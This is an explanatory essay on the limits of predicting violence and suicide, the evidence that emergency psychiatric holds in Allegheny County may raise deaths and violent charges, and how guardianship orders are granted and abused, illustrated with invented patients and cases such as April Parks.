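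Mossman doubts that moderately accurate tools are of much practical use. He imagines 320 hospital patients, a quarter of whom will be seriously violent, and a tool with 75% sensitivity and specificity. Patients the tool flags have a 50% risk of serious violence, and those it clears have a 10% risk. As he says, few clinicians would relax about a patient with a 10% risk, so the tool changes little. He thinks a tool would have to be nearly infallible to help, with an AUC of 0.99. In his example, such a tool flags 95% of violent patients and clears 95% of the others, and 86% of those it flags will be violent. But at a base rate of 3%, 63% of the people flagged by even that tool would not be violent.

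### Tools for predicting violence

Since the 1990s, clinicians have increasingly used structured tools instead of relying only on their own impressions. Some add up risk factors into a score. Others give clinicians a checklist and leave the final rating to their judgement.

The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study followed patients after they left psychiatric hospitals in several American cities. Researchers interviewed the patients and people who knew them, so they also learned of violence that never reached the police. Using data on 939 patients, they built a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. Steadman, who worked on the study, reports that 18.6% of the patients were violent within 20 weeks. The team called a group high-risk if its rate of violence was at least about twice that, and low-risk if it was at most about half. The high-risk groups averaged 45%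 and the low-risk groups 5%. More than a quarter of the patients fitted neither category.

A ninefold difference is impressive, though most people in the high-risk groups were still not violent. But the team had built the tree from these same patients, which tends to make it look more accurate than it would be on new ones. When Monahan and colleagues tested software based on this approach with new patients in 2005, they expected violence rates of 1% in the low-risk group and 64% in the high-risk group. They found 9% and 35%, or 9% and 49% with a slightly broader definition of violence. Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, gives AUCs of 0.63 and 0.70 for the replication.

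Buchanan also explains the "number needed to detain", the number of flagged people a hospital would have to detain to prevent one from being violent. It equals one divided by the positive predictive value. One widely used tool, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 63% in one validation study. If 17% of patients would be violent, a hospital using the tool would have to detain 3.5 people for each act prevented. For serious violence alone, with a base rate of 3.6%, the hospital would have to detain 15. Making the tool 20% more sensitive would reduce that number only to 13.

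The largest pooled estimate comes from *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), which combined 73 samples with 24,847 people in 13 countries. The tools designed for violence rated 92% of the people who later became violent as moderate or high risk, but they rated only 36% of those who did not as low risk. The median positive predictive value was 41%, which gives a number needed to detain of about two.

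A hospital would have had to hold two people to prevent one violent offence, compared with only about three if it had picked patients at random, because the median base rate in these samples was 32%. Follow-up across the whole review averaged just over four years, so preventing every offence the review counted might require holding people for years, whereas an emergency hold lasts days. If the base rate were 3% and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 4% of the flags would be correct, and a hospital would have to hold more than 20 people to prevent one violent offence.

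Fazel and colleagues concluded that these tools should not be the sole basis for deciding on detention or release. They were more hopeful about using them to identify people who are safe to discharge, because 91% of the people rated low-risk did not become violent, compared with about 68% of everyone assessed. But the tools rated relatively few people low-risk. Most patients who did not become violent were rated moderate or high risk, so a hospital that waited for a low rating before discharging patients would hold most of the harmless ones.

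A newer review suggests little progress. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (2023), Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues examined 50 studies of people leaving secure hospitals. For the four tools with enough good data on violent reoffending, pooled AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. They judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias, but thought their rating method, designed for general medicine, might be too strict for this field.

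Only one of the 50 studies reported calibration, which is whether, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% risk go on to be violent. A tool can rank patients well and still exaggerate everybody's risk. A court has to decide whether one person's risk is high enough to justify confinement, which it can't do from a ranking alone. The share of "high-risk" people who become violent also varies widely from place to place, so a hospital cannot safely rely on the percentages in a tool's manual.

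Ogonah and colleagues also found that ten questions about a patient's history predicted violence about as well as the full 20-item checklist they came from. The shorter version saves staff time, but because patients cannot change their history, someone who has recovered, stopped drinking and taken medication for five years could score much the same as on the day of admission.

### Suicide and machine learning

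Suicide is a harder case for protective confinement than violence, because the hospital confines the same person it wants to protect. Suicide is also much rarer. In 1983 the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny imagined a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity for patients like his own, about one in 200 of whom died by suicide. Two-thirds of its positive results would have been false.

Existing tools produce many false positives. *Suicide risk assessment among psychiatric inpatients* pooled studies of models for predicting suicide in hospital and found an AUC of 0.83, higher than most violence tools achieve. But in the six cohort studies that allowed the calculation, only 0.43% of patients in the high-risk category died by suicide, about one in 230. The models also missed nearly half of the deaths. With other scales and settings, about 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide and about 26% harmed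 themselves, which is much more common.

Machine learning lets researchers use thousands of details from medical records without weighting each one by hand. In September 2025, Matthew Spittal and colleagues published a review in *PLOS Medicine* of 53 studies that had used it to predict suicide and self-harm, drawing on more than 35 million records. About 6% of the people the algorithms classed as high-risk later died by suicide, and fewer than 20% came back to a health service after harming themselves. The algorithms had classed more than half of those who later died by suicide or harmed themselves as low-risk. These results are close to those of the older scales.

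More powerful models may do better, but suicide among inpatients will still be rare. If a new model caught the same share of inpatient suicides as the existing ones, half of its alarms would be correct only if it also cleared roughly 99.9% of the patients who were going to survive. Nobody knows whether medical records contain enough information for that. In discussing violence, Buchanan raises the possibility that chance affects each individual as well as the group, so that if the same year happened again, different patients might offend. If so, there is a limit to how well any method can predict.

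Many uses of prediction do not need that accuracy. A nurse can telephone 230 patients in a few days, and the calls are worthwhile if they reach one who would have died. Locking up the same 230 people is much harder to defend, even before counting any harm that hospitalization itself does to people at risk of suicide.

### Errors that nobody sees

Steadman describes the case of John Richards, an Albany man accused of stabbing two strangers. A judge reluctantly released him in 1973 because no one could find the victims and witnesses. Within a month, police arrested him for a fatal stabbing. After this and three other cases, a local newspaper argued that officials who could not recognise dangerous patients should not have their jobs.

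No newspaper could have run a similar story about a harmless patient who was confined, because nobody knew which patients were harmless. If a psychiatrist says a man is dangerous and the court confines him, his good behaviour looks like proof that confinement works. Steadman thinks this is why psychiatrists kept the public's confidence despite their poor results. It also gives them a strong reason to err on the side of confinement, since only a wrongful release can make the news.

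Confinement and treatment can also make predictions look worse than they were. If a clinic rates a man as high-risk, persuades him to stop drinking and visits him every week, that help may keep him out of trouble. A researcher will then count him as a false positive. Ogonah and colleagues point out that most studies do not record enough about supervision to separate these cases from real mistakes. Fazel and colleagues checked for this problem indirectly, by comparing studies that followed patients forward in time with studies that worked back from old records, and found no difference.

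The best evidence on false positives comes from patients whom a court freed against the hospital's judgement, like Kozol's 49 offenders and the patients released after *Baxstrom* and *Dixon*. Following up the people a hospital chooses to release doesn't show how many of those it confines are false positives, because it keeps the ones it considers most dangerous. A trial that released some borderline patients at random would give a clearer answer, but any official who approved one would be held responsible for the first person hurt.

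## Emergency psychiatric holds and what follows them

Something close to a randomized trial of emergency psychiatric holds has happened by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The next free doctor in an emergency department usually decides whether to hold a new psychiatric patient, and some doctors hold far more people than others. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used this variation to estimate how holds affect people whom some doctors would hold and others would not. It found that a hold made these people more likely to die by suicide or overdose and to be charged with a violent crime.

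Irene is too old for the study, which covers adults under 65. Paul Hruska, another invented example, is 34 and works in a Pittsburgh warehouse. He has been drinking heavily since his girlfriend left, and one night he texts his sister that he wants to die. She drives over, finds he has been saving up sleeping pills, and calls the county.

### From the telephone call to the ward

When a relative calls, a county delegate decides whether the account justifies an examination. The delegate may refuse if the caller did not witness the behaviour or if the behaviour does not suggest danger. Delegates certify 84% of calls. Among the 27 delegates who handled the most calls, certification rates ranged from 73% to 95%. Police officers and doctors can send someone for examination without asking a delegate. In the study, relatives started about half of the cases, police officers 22.5% and medical professionals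 17.5%. Black residents make up 13.5% of the county's population but more than a quarter of the people examined.

Police then take Paul to an emergency department. Swartz, Moore and Lazar (2025) compared commitment statutes across the United States and note that many make police responsible for this transport, which can traumatise the people they pick up.

As in Irene's case, a doctor must see Paul within two hours. The doctor talks to him and his sister, then decides alone whether to hold him for up to five days. In 42% of cases, the patient goes to the county's main psychiatric hospital, where the doctor is a psychiatrist. At other hospitals, the doctor may not be a psychiatrist. Pim Welle, one of the researchers and the chief data scientist at the county's human services department, once asked a doctor how often he felt certain at the end of an examination, and the doctor answered "rarely",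 according to Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*.

If the doctor holds Paul, a different team treats him on a psychiatric ward. That team decides whether to ask the court for more time, and the first hearing usually takes place about three days after the emergency doctor's decision. Between June 2014 and the end of 2023, the people in the study went through these stages:

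| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor examined them | 16,630 | |
| The doctor held them for up to 5 days | 12,909 | 78% |
| The hospital asked for up to 20 days | 6,551 | 51% |
| The court agreed | 4,759 | 73% |
| The hospital asked for up to 90 days | 1,054 | 22% |
| The court agreed | 954 | 91% |
| The hospital asked for up to 180 days | 141 | 15% |

About half of the people doctors held never had a hearing, because the hospital did not ask to keep them. They were held on one emergency doctor's judgement alone. When the hospital did ask, the court turned down more than a quarter of the first requests.

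The county uses this power more often than the table shows, because the table includes only first examinations of adults aged 18 to 64 that suited the researchers' method. The researchers started with 45,100 examinations of 27,689 people.

### National counts

Nobody knows how many people American hospitals hold involuntarily for psychiatric reasons. For *Incidences of Involuntary Psychiatric Detentions in 25 U.S. States* (2020), Gi Lee and David Cohen searched state health and court websites and found usable counts for half the states. Annual rates of emergency detention ranged from 29 per 100,000 people in Connecticut to 966 in Florida. In 2014, 24 states with just over half of the US population recorded 591,402 detentions, or 357 per 100,000. If the other states were similar, the national total would be about 1.2 million a year.

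Much of the 33-fold difference between Connecticut and Florida probably comes from how each state counts. Florida counts examinations, so its figure can include people whom a doctor saw and sent home. Most states count detentions instead of people, and 22% of Florida's detentions and 10% of Colorado's were repeats. Fifteen of the 25 states did not separate short holds from long ones. Colorado had left out hospitals that lacked a state designation to take these patients. When it began counting holds at those hospitals, it found 18,701 more in eight months.

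*Involuntary Inpatient Civil Commitment* (2025), by Mustafa Karakus and colleagues, extended the search to 2022 and obtained figures for 32 states and the District of Columbia. Rates rose significantly in nine states and the District, and fell significantly in none. Psychiatric News' *Civil Commitment Rates Vary Dramatically Across States* (2025) reports that these rates averaged about 214 per 100,000 and ranged from 13.5 in Tennessee to 876 in Florida. In seven of the states without figures, officials said no state office was keeping count.

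The drop from 357 to 214 does not mean that holds became rarer, because the two studies cover different states and kinds of order. Lee and Cohen also divided all the detentions by the combined population of the states they studied, so Florida and California strongly influenced their rate. Karakus and colleagues thought the gaps between states mostly reflected differences in record-keeping. They found that health departments reported much higher rates than courts did, as one would expect if many holds end before any court hears of them.

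Allegheny County's rate is 307 per 100,000, close to Lee and Cohen's national figure, but a similar rate is little evidence that its holds work as they do elsewhere.

### Comparing strict and lenient doctors

Emanuel and colleagues compared people whom doctors held with people they released, and found no significant difference in deaths or charges for violent crimes. But doctors try to hold the people in most danger, so holds could save lives even if this comparison shows no benefit.

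Researchers can get around the problem if something close to chance, called an instrumental variable, influences who is held. It must not affect what happens to people in any other way. In Allegheny County, the instrumental variable was how readily a patient's doctor held other patients, compared with colleagues on the same shift pattern at the same hospital. Of the 424 doctors, the most lenient held 11% of the people they examined, and 46 held everyone. After adjustment for hospital and shift, doctors near the lenient end held 64% and those near the strict end held 93%.

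Suppose 10,000 people see strict doctors, who hold 9,300 of them, and 10,000 similar people see lenient doctors, who hold 6,400. If chance decided who saw whom, the two groups should contain the same mix of people. Suppose the strict doctors' patients later face 75 more charges of violent crime. The only relevant difference between the groups is the 2,900 extra holds, so

effect of a hold = 75 / 2,900 = 2.6 percentage points

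The researchers did the same division with regression estimates. Raising a doctor's tendency to hold by ten points raised a patient's own chance of being held by 8.3 points and the chance of a violent charge by about 0.21 points. (One sentence in the paper puts the second figure at 2.6 points, but its table of results does not support that.)

The result applies only to people whom a strict doctor would hold and a lenient one would release. The researchers call them "judgment call" cases and estimate that they make up about 43% of the people examined. Paul could easily be one of them. A doctor might hold him because of the pills, or might decide that he is drunk and miserable and will be safe on his sister's sofa. The records don't show which individuals belong to the group, but the researchers could estimate its overall makeup. Compared with everyone examined, more of them were men, and more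 had previously faced criminal charges or visited an emergency department.

The study says nothing about people so ill that every doctor would hold them. For them, a hold could be lifesaving.

### The effects after three months

The base rates in this table are estimates of what happens to judgment-call patients whom doctors release. The confidence intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

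| Within three months of the examination | If released | Added by a hold | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 2.6 points | 0.4 to 4.8 points |
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 1.0 point | 0.2 to 1.8 points |

The study became known for its central estimate that holds nearly double both risks. The data are also consistent with holds raising the risk of death by less than a fifth, or more than doubling it.

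In the earlier calculation about Irene and the nursing home, a restriction could be worthwhile only if the chance of harm without it (p) was larger than the chance with it (q). For judgment-call patients, this study estimates that the chance of death by suicide or overdose is 1.1% without a hold (p) and 2.1% with one (q). If that is right, a hold makes such a death more likely, so how terrible the death would be is no longer a reason to impose one.

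The gap remained after a year, by which time a hold had added an estimated 2.4 percentage points to the risk of death and 3.3 percentage points to the risk of being charged with a violent crime. From the death estimate, the researchers calculate that holds in judgment-call cases lead to about 17 extra deaths a year in the county.

The finding about violent charges is more robust than the finding about deaths. The estimated effect on violent charges rose to 4.6 points when the researchers dropped cases that police had referred, and stayed between 1.7 and 3.4 points when they changed the minimum number of cases per doctor or built the instrument in other ways. The estimated increase in deaths was always positive but sometimes smaller. It fell to 0.5 and 0.6 points with two alternative instruments, and to 0.7 points when the researchers counted deaths whether or not the person had already faced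 a criminal charge. None of these three estimates was statistically significant.

### Lost work and housing

Paul's employer may not hear from him for five days, or for 25. Emanuel and colleagues suspect that this kind of disruption causes much of the harm. They had wage records for just under half of the people in the study. In the quarter after the examination, a hold reduced judgment-call patients' earnings by an estimated $1,128, which the paper describes as a 19% fall.

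It is believable that holds reduce earnings, but the estimated size of the loss is doubtful. The 19% figure compares the loss with the average earnings of people who had jobs. Many judgment-call patients had none, and those whom doctors released earned an estimated average of only $1,253 in that quarter. If both estimates were right, a hold would have wiped out nearly all their earnings. For the quarter of the examination, the estimated loss is larger than the estimated earnings, which is impossible.

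Lost wages also do not explain the deaths well. The researchers found no significant loss of earnings among people who stayed five days or less, yet deaths in that group rose by an estimated 1.4 points, slightly more than in the whole sample. Both estimates are imprecise, so they weaken this explanation without ruling it out.

The evidence on housing is even thinner. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, a hold raised the chance of entering one within a month by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%, but this result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Someone might lose their home after a hold because they cannot pay the rent, or because a relative will not live with someone a doctor has officially called dangerous.

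The researchers found little support for another plausible explanation, that people lose their drug tolerance on the ward and then overdose at home. Deaths also rose among people with no diagnosis of substance use disorder. Nor did holds make people more likely to attend outpatient appointments or collect antipsychotic medication afterwards. Welle thinks the medication figures deserve more attention because they suggest people filled fewer prescriptions after a hold, though the sample was too small to be sure.

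### The critics

The writer Freddie deBoer, who has been in psychiatric hospitals himself, made the most detailed attack in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, which called for a retraction. One of his main complaints is that the people doctors held were sicker to begin with. Among patients with available diagnoses, 45% of those held did have a serious mental illness, compared with 29% of those released. But the study compares patients of strict doctors with patients of lenient ones, not held patients with released ones. DeBoer also describes judgment-call patients as people two doctors had disagreed about, but only one doctor decided each case.

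He has a stronger case when he doubts that doctors are assigned by chance. A nurse might steer a difficult patient to a particular colleague, and no database would record it. The researchers reduced this risk by excluding repeat patients, whom hospitals sometimes send back to the same doctor. They also checked whether strict doctors saw patients who differed in age, sex, past emergency visits or reason for referral, and found no significant pattern. This check cannot rule out an unrecorded difference, but that difference would have to be unrelated to everything the county recorded.

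DeBoer's most serious objection seems to be that doctors do more than decide on holds. A lenient doctor may also be better at sending people home safely, for example by persuading Paul's sister to take the pills away and stay the night. Benefits of the doctor's skill would then look like benefits of release. The researchers answer that emergency doctors do not treat patients on the ward or decide how long they stay. That addresses differences in the care of people who are held, but not of those who are released. If lenient doctors were better at discharging patients, the study still shows that patients did worse when they saw a strict doctor, and better training in safe discharge might be a remedy.

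The method also assumes that strict doctors are strict with every kind of patient. If one doctor mainly holds suicidal patients and another mainly holds aggressive ones, the estimate mixes different decisions together. Welle told Aftab that doctors' tendencies were fairly constant across groups of patients, but the paper's appendix suggests a weaker pattern. Doctors who held more of one kind of patient did tend to hold more of another, but the slopes were only about 0.2 to 0.4. Noise may explain part of this, because the average doctor had only 39 cases to divide among the groups. The results held up when the researchers measured strictness separately for people reported as a danger to others and people who were not.

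The researchers repeated their estimates in *A Danger to Self and Others* (Liberty Street Economics, October 2025), where a reader pointed out that holds had no significant effect on criminal charges overall. That is true, but the estimate for all charges is so imprecise that it is consistent with the increase in violent charges.

Where the findings apply matters at least as much as the disputes about method. In 2012 a man with a history of involuntary hospitalization opened fire at Pittsburgh's Western Psychiatric Hospital and killed a therapist. The researchers think the attack made local doctors more willing to hold people. In a county that held half of the people it examined, the judgment-call patients would be more seriously ill, and holds might help them. The Allegheny findings are therefore most relevant to places that already hold most of the people they examine and are considering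 holding more.

### Veterans after a suicide attempt

Eric Ross and colleagues studied a similar question among US veterans in a paper that *JAMA Psychiatry* published online in October 2023. They used the records of 196,610 patients who came to emergency or urgent care departments between 2010 and 2015 with suicidal thoughts or after a suicide attempt. Doctors admitted about 72% of them, and the researchers used machine learning to adjust for differences between these patients and those sent home.

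On average, admission made almost no difference to the estimated risk of a suicide attempt over the next year, which was 11.9% with admission and 12.0% without. But for people who had attempted suicide within the past day, admission lowered the risk by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on their diagnosis. The review *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* notes that admission had no such benefit for people with suicidal thoughts alone, or for people who had attempted suicide two to seven days earlier.

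Ross and colleagues also estimated that admission reduced the risk of a suicide attempt for about 28% of patients and increased it for 24%. They calculated that doctors who could tell these groups apart could prevent 16% of the attempts while admitting 13% fewer people.

Someone had reported a suicide attempt in an estimated 59% of Allegheny's judgment-call cases, more than in the sample as a whole. The data therefore don't support reconciling the two studies by assuming that almost every doctor holds someone who attempted suicide the day before, which would leave only milder cases in the judgment-call group. Other differences between the studies may matter more. Ross and colleagues studied hospital admission in general, whereas the Allegheny study covered involuntary hospitalization. They also counted suicide attempts instead of deaths, and their patients were veterans in a health system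 that could follow them up afterwards.

The veterans study is weaker on one point, because it can adjust only for differences in the records. HMP Global Learning Network lists this among seven limitations the researchers acknowledged. If doctors admitted some patients because of signs of danger they did not write down, the study would underestimate the benefit of admission.

For both groups, the days after discharge are dangerous. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* found that veterans' suicide rate in the first week after leaving hospital was about four times the average for the following year. People enter hospital when they are most at risk, so this does not prove that hospitals cause suicides. But a hold protects Paul less than it seems to if he goes home after five days with his job gone and nobody checking on him.

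### Why holds grow longer

Fear of blame encourages doctors to hold people like Paul. In Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab writes that many holds serve mainly to protect the doctor. If Paul goes home and kills himself, his family may sue and the medical board may investigate, but nobody will blame the doctor if the hospital holds him and he dies three months later, after losing his job. Aftab concludes that the patient should go home when reasonable clinicians would disagree, though most American clinicians learn the opposite.

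The same fear probably lengthens holds. A ward doctor who is unsure about discharging Paul can ask the court for 20 more days. If the court refuses and something goes wrong, the court is responsible.

A shortage of beds adds to the delay. NRI's *Use of State Psychiatric Hospitals, 2025* (2025), a draft survey of state agencies, reports that 43 states were short of inpatient psychiatric beds. Patients may then wait in an emergency department, under guard but with little treatment. A hospital that has used up most of the hold this way has more reason to ask for an extension. Washington's highest court ruled in 2014 that a lack of psychiatric beds did not justify keeping committed patients in emergency departments. In 2021, New Hampshire's highest court required a hearing within three days of an emergency certification, even if the patient was still waiting for a bed. A shortage can also shorten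 stays, because a full ward has to discharge someone before it can admit anyone else.

Hospitals paid by the day have the strongest financial incentive to keep patients longer when they have beds to spare, because an empty bed brings in no money but still requires staff. In Allegheny County, a day in a psychiatric ward costs about $670, and the typical stay covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, lasts 12.5 days.

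In September 2024, Jessica Silver-Greenberg and Katie Thomas reported in *The New York Times* that Acadia Healthcare, one of the largest chains of psychiatric hospitals in the United States, had held patients who did not appear to meet the legal standard, and had often tried to keep them until their insurance ran out. One patient, a social worker, had gone for help adjusting her medication and spent six days in a Florida hospital. Former employees described pressure to fill beds and to make patients sound sicker in their records so that insurers would approve more days. Acadia replied that the cases were not representative and that clinicians based their decisions on patients' needs.

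Later that month, Acadia agreed to pay $19.85 million to settle federal and state allegations that it had billed public insurance programmes for unnecessary inpatient care between 2014 and 2017. The allegations covered hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Michigan and Nevada, and included failing to discharge patients who no longer needed to be there. Acadia did not admit liability. It also disclosed that federal prosecutors in New York and a grand jury in Missouri had asked for information about its admissions, lengths of stay and billing.

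The Acadia reporting shows what daily payment can encourage, but not how many hospitals behave this way. Daily payment also does not easily explain the Allegheny results, because the emergency doctors there did not run the wards that received their patients, and 46 of those doctors still held every person they examined.

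## Guardianship and conservatorship in practice, and their abuse

An ordinary guardianship has no end date, unlike an emergency hold, which lasts days. A mistake at the hearing can therefore last for decades, and a dishonest guardian may have years to profit.

### From petition to order

If Irene's daughter petitions for guardianship, Irene is supposed to get a lawyer and a hearing, and the judge is supposed to require convincing evidence of incapacity, usually from a doctor, before granting a full or limited order. The guardian then reports to the court, usually once a year.

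Journalists made the first large check on whether courts followed these steps. In 1987 the Associated Press sent reporters to courts in every state, where they examined more than 2,200 randomly selected files on older people under guardianship. Associated Press' *Guardianship* (1987) and the other stories in the series reported these results:

| Step | What the files showed |
|---|---|
| Hearing | 49% of the people did not attend, and 25% of files had no sign of a hearing |
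| Lawyer | 44% of the people had none |
| Medical evidence | 34% of files had none |
| Grounds | 8% gave "advanced age" as a reason |
| Accounts of the person's money | Missing or incomplete in 48% of files |
| Anything after the appointment | 13% of files held only the original order |

Some of this may have been poor filing, since a clerk can lose the record of a proper hearing. But if a guardian never sent in accounts, no judge could have checked them.

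Having a lawyer did not always help. Associated Press reporters watched the Florida hearing of Billie, a 74-year-old woman who wanted to go back to her apartment. Her court-appointed lawyer had tried to waive the hearing, telling the court that she was arrogant and, in his "lay opinion", had Alzheimer's disease. It went ahead only because one of her three examiners thought she was competent. She could not name her bank or the last several presidents, and after a few more questions the official in charge gave a retired stranger authority over her. Those questions tested her memory, whereas a functional assessor would have asked whether she understood what living alone would involve.

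*Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud, Full Report* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023), a study funded by the US Department of Justice, credits the series with prompting congressional hearings and new laws in all 50 states. Practice has changed less than the statutes. In 2018 Maine became the first state to adopt a new model law that treats guardianship as a last resort. Disability Rights Maine, an advocacy group, then collected 2,334 cases filed between 2019 and 2021. Three-quarters of the people facing guardianship in those cases had no lawyer, according to Disability Scoop's *Adults In Guardianships Often Never Receive Legal Counsel* (2024). They were generally entitled to one only if they asked or the court saw a need.

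People with lawyers were less likely to be placed under guardianship. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview* (2026) reports that in 2021, 33% of cases with a lawyer ended without a guardianship, compared with 21% of cases without one. Courts imposed a full guardianship on 56% of people with a lawyer and 76% of people without one.

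William Avantaggio, a Maine probate judge, told The Maine Monitor that the link between not having a lawyer and receiving a broader guardianship order was probably correlation (*In Maine's probate courts, most adults placed in guardianships don't have lawyers*). When a person's need for a guardian is profound and obvious, he said, a lawyer is less likely to be involved and the order is likely to be broader. He is probably right about part of the gap, because a person who can ask for a lawyer is likely to be more capable than one who cannot.

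But if courts leave out the lawyer whenever incapacity looks obvious, nobody tests whether the person is actually incapacitated. In one of the 1987 cases, an 83-year-old Indiana farmer named Tod Porterfield went into a nursing home under a guardianship because a petition said he had Alzheimer's disease. No doctor had diagnosed it, and the claim came from a social worker at a hospital that had treated him for stomach problems. He eventually had the order overturned.

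Some states are narrowing the right to a lawyer in guardianship cases, while others are strengthening it. A Washington law enacted in 2026 limits appointed lawyers to people who object to the petition, though someone who does not understand what a guardianship is may not know to object. A 2025 Utah law made exceptions to the right for people with intellectual disabilities. Kansas now requires lawyers to argue for what their clients want, as far as they can determine it. Maine's highest court went further in a case brought by a disabled man who blamed his lawyer for his failure to end his guardianship. According to a news report reposted by NASGA (2026), a group that campaigns against guardianship abuse, the court held that lawyers in these cases must be effective and set out how people can challenge those who are not.

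### Rights lost and duties owed

A full order takes away Irene's control of her home, medical care and money, and in some states it can also require her to get permission to marry. Whether she could vote depends on which state she lives in. The Center for American Progress's *Democracy Denied for Disabled Americans* lists nine states that bar people under guardianship from voting and nine, including Pennsylvania, that do not restrict their voting. Most other states remove the right to vote only if a court finds that the person lacks the capacity to vote.

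The guardian owes Irene a duty in return, and the law describes it in two ways. Under a best-interest standard, the guardian must do whatever will benefit Irene most. Under a substituted-judgment standard, the guardian must decide as Irene would have decided. Slides from the Maine Department of Health and Human Services, whose staff act as guardians for some adults, put substituted judgment first and allow best interest only when nobody knows what the person would have chosen.

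Suppose Irene always said she would rather risk a fall at home than live in an institution. A best-interest guardian could still choose the nursing home because it is safer. A guardian using substituted judgment would have to weigh the injury (H) and the loss of her home (C) as Irene would. That guardian would probably pay for aides until the money ran out.

Substituted judgment is harder to apply when a person seems to have changed. If Irene, once fiercely private, now enjoys the company in a residential home, her guardian has to choose between her old values and her present pleasure. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the values people held when competent should prevail. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that this can sacrifice the person who exists now to the convictions of someone who has, in effect, gone. Her objection seems strongest for everyday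 matters, where a guardian can see whether Irene is content. Judges face a more practical difficulty, because a guardian can claim that Irene would have wanted almost any choice, and Irene, who is best placed to deny it, may be unable to do so.

### Why most orders are full

Maine's statute requires judges to grant only the powers that a person's limitations and demonstrated needs make necessary. But more than 90% of the guardianships in the Maine study were full. The Center for American Progress reports that an average of 96% of guardianships in Virginia were full between 2015 and 2021.

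There are good reasons for some of these orders. Irene's dementia will get worse, so a limited order that fits her in March may be too narrow by Christmas, and her daughter would have to return to court at Irene's expense. The people who reach a judge may also be unusually impaired, because families with milder problems often manage with a power of attorney. The Maine Monitor's *The decision that can last a lifetime* reports that some relatives of adults with disabilities in Maine consider full guardianship essential for protecting those adults from scams and abuse.

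These reasons do not easily explain a rate of 96%. Many people under guardianship are young adults with intellectual disabilities. Their condition may be stable for decades, and they may be able to make some decisions but not others. A full order is easier for everyone except the person it covers, because the judge does not have to work out which decisions Irene can still make, and a bank or hospital does not have to read the order to find out who can sign.

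A court can harm people by issuing unnecessary or overly broad orders even if every guardian is honest, and a search for criminal convictions would not reveal this harm. Teaster and colleagues call it "systemic guardianship abuse" to distinguish it from theft or neglect by an individual guardian.

### Counting cases and money

The usual national figures are 1.3 million open cases and about $50 billion in assets under conservatorship, both from 2016 estimates by the National Center for State Courts, a research organisation that serves state judges. Justice in Aging, an advocacy organisation for older people in poverty, points out that these figures rest on only a handful of states with reasonably reliable records. In 2011 the center had estimated 1.5 million cases, excluding conservatorships, by projecting from four states that could separate adult guardianships from other cases. It warned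 that the real total could be under one million or over three million.

The center also reported about 176,000 new filings in 2015. That rate would account for 1.3 million open cases if courts granted every petition and the average guardianship lasted a little over seven years. Nobody has the national data to check either assumption.

Guardianship records are poor because clerks designed their systems to track cases only until the judge decides, which is when the court's work ends in most lawsuits. In a guardianship, supervision is only starting at that point. Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Scan of the Legal, Policy, and Practice Context and Considerations*, found that some states code a case as "closed" on the day the judge appoints the guardian, and that some judges have an incentive to close cases quickly. Counties also keep records that their state cannot combine. Officials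 in at least 14 states said they could readily produce a total, up from very few in 2018.

Legal Services Corporation's *Understanding Adult Guardianship Through Civil Court Data* (2025) reports filing rates by state for 2016 to 2023, but these count incoming cases, including reopened ones, and do not show how many people have a guardian today. Some Maine probate courts told The Maine Monitor that they did not know whether the adults in their guardianship cases were alive.

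### How a guardian can exploit someone

An ordinary thief has to worry that Irene will notice, complain and hire a lawyer. A guardian who steals from her has less to fear:

- The guardian controls the money she would need for a lawyer.
- The guardian's fees, and usually those of the guardian's lawyer, come out of her estate.
- A court has declared her incapable, so others may treat her complaint as a symptom.
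- The court learns how she is doing mainly from the guardian's own reports.

Suppose Irene has $150,000 and tries to end the guardianship. Her lawyer and the guardian's lawyer each spend 100 hours on the case at $300 an hour. Unless a judge decides otherwise, Irene pays both lawyers, which costs her $60,000, or 40% of her savings, even if she wins. This arrangement also benefits guardians who have done nothing wrong. That is partly deliberate, because few people would take the job if they had to pay for their own defence.

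Overworked guardians can do similar damage without stealing anything. In 1987 the Associated Press found one professional guardian with 400 wards. A guardian who works 2,000 hours a year can give each of 400 wards five hours, and the easiest way to look after someone in that time is to put them in an institution and leave them there.

### April Parks

April Parks ran a guardianship business in Las Vegas. In 2013 she arrived at the home of Rudy and Rennie North, a retired couple whose daughter lived nearby, and told them she was their guardian. A court had appointed her at a hearing they knew nothing about. She moved them into an assisted living facility and disposed of many of their belongings, as Rachel Aviv described in *The New Yorker* in 2017.

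Parks had hundreds of other clients over the years. According to Teaster and colleagues, she placed people in unacceptable facilities, charged unreasonably high fees and kept concerned relatives and friends from seeing them. A grand jury indicted her in 2017 on more than 200 felony counts. Prosecutors accused her of billing several clients for the same hours and filing false documents with the court. She pleaded guilty to exploitation, theft and perjury. In January 2019, a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison and ordered more than $500,000 in restitution.

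Her perjury conviction shows the weakness of relying on guardians' reports. She had filed the paperwork the court required, which was supposed to protect her clients. Somebody would have had to compare her invoices across clients' files to discover the double billing, and a judge who reviews one estate at a time has no reason to do that.

In a similar case in San Diego decades earlier, judges routinely approved a lawyer's annual accounts for his ward, Joshua Baily. The first person to become suspicious was a friend, after Baily's death. The Associated Press reported that the lawyer had stolen cash and bonds worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. He was convicted of theft and perjury in 1983.

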